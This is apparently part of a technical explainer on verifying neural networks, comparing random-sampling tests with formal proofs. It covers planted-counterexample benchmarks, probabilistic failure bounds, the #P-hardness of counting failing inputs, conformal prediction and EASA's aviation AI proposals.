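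Sensor noise is one reason a sampled maximum can fall short. If the network's estimate responds almost linearly to the noise in each of its twelve readings, the largest error occurs when every noise term is at the worst end of its range. With uniform and independent noise, the chance that a draw puts all twelve in the worst tenth of their ranges is 1 in 10¹². The solver covers this combination directly. The combination may be improbable enough for the engineer to accept, but a sampled maximum should not be described as a limit that includes it.

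### Counterexamples planted to escape a search

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which every requirement has a hidden counterexample. Any proof a verifier reports on it is therefore wrong.

The failures have to be hard to find, because a verifier that found one by gradient search would stop before attempting a proof. A designer can hide a failure by training the network to give a wrong answer at a chosen input and, at the same time, correct answers at any other inputs where a gradient search finds failures during training. The trained network then has a known failure that few gradients lead to, much like the bump in the ten-input example network.

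The 2025 version had 50 queries, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to all of them. NeuralSAT found counterexamples to 30 and claimed to have proved 12 others, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. The two tools' 30 claimed proofs were all false.

Under the strict rule, the organisers still awarded points for the false proofs. The planted counterexamples apparently violated the requirements by so little that they did not count against the other tools after rounding. Under the tolerant rule, NeuralSAT's score on the benchmark fell from 420 points to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700. Every answer was known in advance, but the organisers had not used this information. They plan to explore using it in future contests.

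α,β-CROWN's perfect score deserves some caution, because its own team designed the benchmark. It did not find all the planted failures in the larger 2026 version.

Gradient search performed very differently in the Airbus study and on SoundnessBench. It found every unstable point in the Airbus networks, but in 2026 SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on it, found none of the failures planted in the SoundnessBench networks. Neither result gives a general success rate, because the Airbus networks had many failures, none deliberately hidden, while the SoundnessBench networks were built to defeat this kind of search. An engineer with an ordinary regression network should expect a result between these two, and cannot tell from a failed search alone which one the network is closer to.

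### Measuring how often random tests miss

None of these comparisons measures how often plain Monte Carlo testing misses a failure in trained regression networks. The Airbus study has exact answers but no results for random sampling. SobolBox combines its sample with optimisation, and some of its missing counterexamples come from queries it did not answer. SoundnessBench contains classifiers with deliberately hidden failures.

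Two studies provide the closest figures. On Webb and colleagues' collision classifier, 10 billion random draws missed about 5% of the false requirements. On Roy and colleagues' optical hardware, 1,000 random settings missed failures in 11 of 39 models. The studies used different numbers of draws and different kinds of variation, so their results can't be averaged into an expected miss rate.

To measure the miss rate of random sampling directly, researchers would need a large collection of regression networks that engineers had trained for real tasks. They would use a complete verifier to identify the false requirements, then test each of those with a fixed number of random draws. The miss rate would be the share of false requirements that no draw violated. The collection would also need to include requirements that are easy to refute, which contest designers often remove.

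The miss rate would depend heavily on how strict the requirements were. In the linear example with 216 loads, the output exceeds a limit of 20 units on about 1 draw in 110, so a short test would find a violation. The output can also exceed a limit of 108 units, but a million draws would almost certainly miss this. A study could therefore get a high or low miss rate on the same network by changing the limit, so it would have to use limits that engineers had set for safety reasons.

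For one application, Airbus already has much of what such a study needs: a sampling procedure, 1,000 test points with exact verdicts for each of two networks, and limits chosen by structural experts. Running the old sampling procedure on the 442 and 448 unstable points would show how many it identifies as unstable, and how that number changes with the number of draws.

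## When a failure probability is enough and when every input matters

In a miss rate, a requirement counts as false if the network violates it at even one input. Some researchers think this is the wrong standard for a trained network and that testers should instead ask how likely a failure is.

### The case for a probability

Mangal and colleagues hypothesize that requirements over a whole input domain should be probabilistic. Because training is partly random, they consider it highly unlikely that a trained network behaves correctly everywhere. The real-world process that supplies the inputs is also random, so a network that fails only at very unlikely inputs might reasonably be called robust. On this view, a proof for every input is unnecessary, and one counterexample is not enough to reject a network.

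Risk analysis also uses probabilities. An engineer multiplies the probability of each failure by the harm it would cause, adds up the results and compares the total with a target. This calculation does not use the mere fact that a counterexample exists. Baluta and colleagues argue that for many applications it is enough to know that the chance of failure is small. They cite suggestions that road-safety standards should set a maximum failure rate for the perception systems of self-driving cars.

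A probability also helps engineers compare networks. Marzari and colleagues point out that when a verifier finds a counterexample in each of two networks, it doesn't show whether one fails in a tiny area and the other almost everywhere. Baluta and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two classifiers. The first has no failures close to a given input but many slightly further away, while the second has a few failures very close by. The first looks better when judged by the distance to the nearest failure, but worse when judged by the share of nearby inputs that fail.

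The point about random training is weaker than it looks because it doesn't apply to every requirement. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so whether the network has a counterexample is fixed too. Engineers can make some requirements hold everywhere by design. If a network's estimate of braking distance must stay between 0 and 5,000 metres, they can add a final step that replaces any lower value with 0 and any higher value with 5,000, so that the requirement holds however the network was trained. A tight limit on the error is harder to guarantee, since Berner and colleagues showed that learning a function accurately at every input can take exponentially many samples. For such requirements, Mangal and colleagues are probably right that some failures will remain in most networks with many inputs.

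### When the inputs are not random draws

A slightly wrong test distribution can invalidate a very low failure probability, as an earlier section showed. But if no part of the domain is more than k times as likely in service as in the test, the failure probability in service is at most k times its value in the test. With k = 10, an upper limit of 3 in a million becomes 3 in 100,000, which may still be acceptable. Suppose instead that a network has ten inputs, the tester draws each one uniformly from its range, and in service each stays within one tenth of that range. That part of the box is 10 billion times as likely in service as in the test, so the limit is useless. A proof that no input in the box fails would still hold, because it applies to any distribution over the box.

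An adversary who can choose the input makes the distribution irrelevant, because they can exploit the weakest point however rare it is. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that the share of failing inputs still matters for some defences. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to the input many times and returns the classifier's most common answer, so a few failures among the noisy copies don't change the result. A regression network could average its outputs over noisy copies in the same way. If 1% of the copies have an error of at most 1 and the rest have none, the average is off by at most 0.01.

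Without such a defence, a low failure probability gives some protection only against an attacker who must search at random. In the ten-input example network, random search needs about 10¹¹ tries to find a failure, but a verifier with access to the weights finds one within 48 halvings of the box. The objection is weak if nobody can manipulate the inputs. To exploit Airbus's load-to-stress network, for instance, an attacker would first have to falsify the loads it receives.

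A control loop can reach a bad input without an adversary. Suppose a controller has one input between 0 and 1 and fails within 10⁻⁹ of some value c. A million uniform draws have about a 0.2% chance of finding this failure. If each control step halves the distance between the input and c, the system enters the failure region from any starting point within 30 steps, or three seconds at ten steps a second. If the bad output doesn't push the input away, the system stays there. The mistake is drawing inputs from the wrong distribution, and a tester can avoid it by drawing them from a simulation of the whole loop, as Zakrzewski suggests. The problem doesn't arise for a network whose outputs don't affect its later inputs.

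When a rare failure could be catastrophic, its probability needs to be very low, such as the 10⁻⁹ typical in civil aviation, but not necessarily zero. It is difficult to show by sampling that a network meets such a target.

Proving that a network never fails inside a large box of inputs can be the easiest way to support a claim that its failure probability is tiny. Suppose a network has ten independent, normally distributed inputs, and a verifier proves that it never fails while every input is within 6.5 standard deviations of its mean. The probability that at least one input falls outside this range is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ even if the network fails everywhere outside the box. This bound depends on the inputs following a normal distribution that far from the mean, which engineers can rarely check.

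### Sampling in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) warn that random sampling may not be acceptable evidence of robustness in a safety case unless someone can show mathematically how the samples relate to the required safety property. They also accept that formal verification can't handle some properties and systems.

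Their own work is on tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the first input is below 0.3, and gives a constant output for each combination of results. Every tree therefore divides the input space into boxes, and a tool can work through the combinations of boxes one by one.

One experiment used tree ensembles with six inputs to predict whether two vehicles would collide. In an ensemble of 20 trees, doubling the maximum depth from 10 questions to 20 raised the accuracy on test samples from 90.4% to 94.2%. But the share of samples at which no input noise of up to 0.05 could cause a misclassification fell from 48.9% to 29.5%. Random noise may seldom hit a harmful combination, so a tester who wants a low failure probability might still prefer the deeper trees, while a tester who needs every noisy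 input to pass would not.

The 3/N limit relates independent draws mathematically to the failure probability in a clear way. The draws therefore meet Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's condition if the safety case needs only that probability and the test distribution is right. For a claim about every input, the tester needs another link between the tests and the claim, such as a proven Lipschitz constant and a known coverage radius.

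The full check was feasible with six inputs but not with many. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could list all the combinations for four trees, but stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours.

### Proven limits on a failure probability

A tester can also combine the two approaches to prove upper and lower limits on the failure probability. A verifier sorts the domain into boxes where every input passes, boxes where every input fails and boxes that it can't yet decide. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the failing boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

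For example, suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an error of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which must not exceed 0.5. The network fails where x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, a triangle in the top right corner that covers 12.5% of the square. The verifier isn't given this information and proceeds by splitting.

1. Divide the square into four equal squares. In three of them, x₁ + x₂ is never above 1.5, so every input passes. The top right square is undecided.
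2. Divide that square into four. The bottom left part passes everywhere. The top right part fails everywhere except at one corner point, which has zero probability. The other two parts are undecided.
3. Keep dividing the undecided squares. Each one produces one passing square, one failing square and two undecided ones.

| Round | Proven to pass | Proven to fail | Undecided | Limits on the failure probability |
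|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% to 25% |
| 2 | 81.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% to 18.75% |
| 3 | 84.375% | 9.375% | 6.25% | 9.375% to 15.625% |
| 10 | 87.476% | 12.476% | 0.049% | 12.476% to 12.524% |

These limits have no confidence level, because they involve no random draws. They are also easy to update when the distribution changes. Suppose high values turn out to be more common in service, so each input has density 2x instead of 1. The tester keeps the squares from round 2 and only recalculates their probabilities. The limits become 19.1% and 46.5%, and the true failure probability is 34.4%. A tester with a uniform random sample would have to reweight the old draws or make new ones.

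Narrow limits require a lot of computation. In this example, each round halves the undecided probability but doubles the number of undecided squares. Reducing the undecided probability below 10⁻⁹ takes 29 rounds and leaves 268 million undecided squares. The number grows faster with more input variables, because the border between passing and failing inputs has more dimensions. For a flat border in a ten-input box, halving the sides of the undecided boxes produces about 2⁹ = 512 times as many.

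### Why exact counting is #P-hard

Calculating the exact failure probability is harder than finding out whether a failure exists. Under a uniform distribution, it means measuring the volume of the failure region, or counting the failing inputs if the computer's numbers have finite precision. Marzari and colleagues explain that this problem is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a puzzle has, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them.

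The hardness comes from counting the solutions of 3-SAT puzzles, the logic puzzles used earlier to show that verification is NP-hard. A small change to that construction shows the connection.

1. Give each of the puzzle's n variables an input between 0 and 1. A value above one half means true, and a value below one half means false. This divides the input box into 2ⁿ equal cells, one for each choice of true and false values.
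2. Pass each input through a steep ramp made of two ReLU units, which turns nearly every value into exactly 0 or 1.
3. Add one unit per clause that equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, and let the network output the sum of these units.
4. Require the output to be at least 0.5.

The network violates this requirement in the cells whose values solve the puzzle. It may be wrong in the thin strips where the ramps rise, but with steep enough ramps the strips' total volume is far less than one cell. So multiplying the failure probability by 2ⁿ and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the number of solutions. The single clause "p or q or not r" holds for seven of the eight choices of values, so its network would have a failure probability of about 7/8.

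Even an approximate count is hard to guarantee. Marzari and colleagues note that no deterministic method can always get within a constant factor of the true count in polynomial time, unless P = NP. Such a method would return zero when a puzzle has no solution and a positive number when it has one, so it would show whether the puzzle can be solved. Random sampling can estimate a failure probability to within 0.001, but this is consistent with the result because that error is far larger than the failure probability of a puzzle with 50 variables and one solution, which is about 10⁻¹⁵.

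An exact method for small cases uses a verifier to check whether a box contains both passing and failing inputs, halves the box if it does, and repeats. Each check can take exponential time. In the two-input example above, the slanted border never lines up with the sides of the boxes, so the halving would stop only at the limit of the computer's precision.

### Proven intervals for aircraft and rocket networks

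Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to choose better places to split. They assume the inputs are normally distributed. Their program picks the undecided box with the highest probability, samples inputs in it and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these samples and uses the tree to divide the box roughly along the border between passing and failing inputs. CROWN, the bound propagation method described earlier, tries to prove that each new box passes or fails everywhere. The samples only guide the splitting, so an unlucky sample can make the interval wider but not wrong.

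Li and colleagues computed intervals for the failure probability of nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs each. The intervals were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide and took about 47 to 386 seconds to compute. For one network, the failure probability is between 2.8% and 7.7%. ProbStar, an earlier tool, gave a wider interval on every network. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, had not finished on any of them after two hours.

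Combining results from two tools can bound a failure probability more tightly than either tool does alone. For one network, Li and colleagues proved that the failure probability is at most 1.53%, but their lower limit was zero to six decimal places. ProbStar's lower limit for the same network was 0.28%. If both tools are correct, the failure probability is between 0.28% and 1.53%.

Ten thousand random draws would estimate a 5% failure probability to within about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is much tighter than most of these proven intervals. Unlike the sampled estimate, a proven interval can't be wrong through bad luck, but these intervals are far less precise than aviation requires. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ would require reducing the undecided probability by a factor of at least 15 million, even for the network with the narrowest interval.

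More inputs made the problem harder. On networks that control a simulated rocket landing, which have nine inputs, the intervals were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide. The widest covers most of the range from 0 to 1, so it gives little information about how safe that network is. Li and colleagues stopped splitting once no undecided box had a probability above one in a thousand, so at least 650 boxes were still undecided for that network. They acknowledge that their method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

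### Boxes checked by sampling

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, which relaxes the proof to save time. The method looks for the inputs that produce a chosen kind of output, such as a safe one. It trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled samples and collects the boxes in which every sample has the chosen output. It then draws new inputs in each box and discards the box if any has a different output.

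The program needs ln(0.001)/ln(0.995), or about 1,379, draws without a failure to show with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of a box is wrong, according to the zero-failure bound. The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP, which proves that its boxes contain no wrong inputs, and with an exact method. VCAS is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and Dubinsrejoin is a simulated flight-control task.

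| Task | Method | Boxes | Share of the target inputs covered | Wrong inputs in the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

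The extra draws matter. Without them, 3.43% of the inputs in the Dubinsrejoin boxes were wrong, more than ten times as many.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. To be equally confident in 1,024 boxes at once, the tester can divide the 0.1% risk among them, which doubles the draws to about 2,761 per box. RF-ProVe skips the new draws for any box that already contains enough training samples. This weakens the guarantee, because the tree placed the box's sides to keep failing samples out, and the zero-failure bound requires the tester to choose the box before drawing the samples.

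RF-ProVe can locate large safe or unsafe areas, which helps engineers decide where to retrain a network or switch to a backup. It can't show that failures are extremely rare, because reducing the permitted share of wrong inputs from 0.5% to 10⁻⁹ would take about 7 billion draws in every box.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the verifier NNV can use instead of its usual proofs, works as follows in its basic form.

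1. Draw m inputs at random from the region to be checked and run the network on each.
2. Give each output a score, such as its distance from the output at the centre of the region.
3. Sort the scores and use one of the largest as the limit.

If the limit is the k-th smallest of the m scores, the score of a new random input from the same distribution will stay within it with probability at least k/(m + 1), because the new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 draws and the largest score as the limit, that probability is at least 99%. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the network's weights or how its outputs are distributed.

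The 99% is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. For the one sample actually drawn, there is a 37% chance that the limit covers less than 99% of inputs. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 99% of inputs needs 299 draws. Wilks's method uses the same ranking argument and gives the same number.

A conformal guarantee covers the next random input, not every input in the region. On the ten-input example network, the 99% limit on the error would almost certainly be zero, even though the network fails at c. So a counterexample doesn't contradict the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that an adversary or a control loop selects.

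### What EASA asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published proposed rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025. EASA says the rules respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2).

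In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper on AI, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA's announcements of the two documents don't mention sampling, stability or formal methods, but they are short summaries, so the omission isn't evidence of what the detailed texts require.

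EASA was more specific in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask a company seeking approval for an AI system whether its evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", how the evidence relates to the safety assessment, and how the company verified that the model is robust and generalises beyond its training data. The paper lists robustness testing among the expected work, but it names no sampling or formal method and sets no number of tests or maximum failure probability.

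A million random draws without a failure could support a claim about normal conditions, but not about abnormal ones that the test distribution left out.

EASA also wants the effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By this principle, a network that only suggests which aircraft parts to inspect first would need less evidence than one that lets an airline skip an inspection.

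The clearest statement on formal methods is in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. It concludes that formal methods can help to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour, for a set of key certification objectives in Issue 02 of the concept paper. It recommends no particular method or tool. The conclusion may have some influence on the new rules, because EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names Issue 02 as the basis for the work. The conclusion gives companies a reason to offer proofs as evidence but does not require them to.
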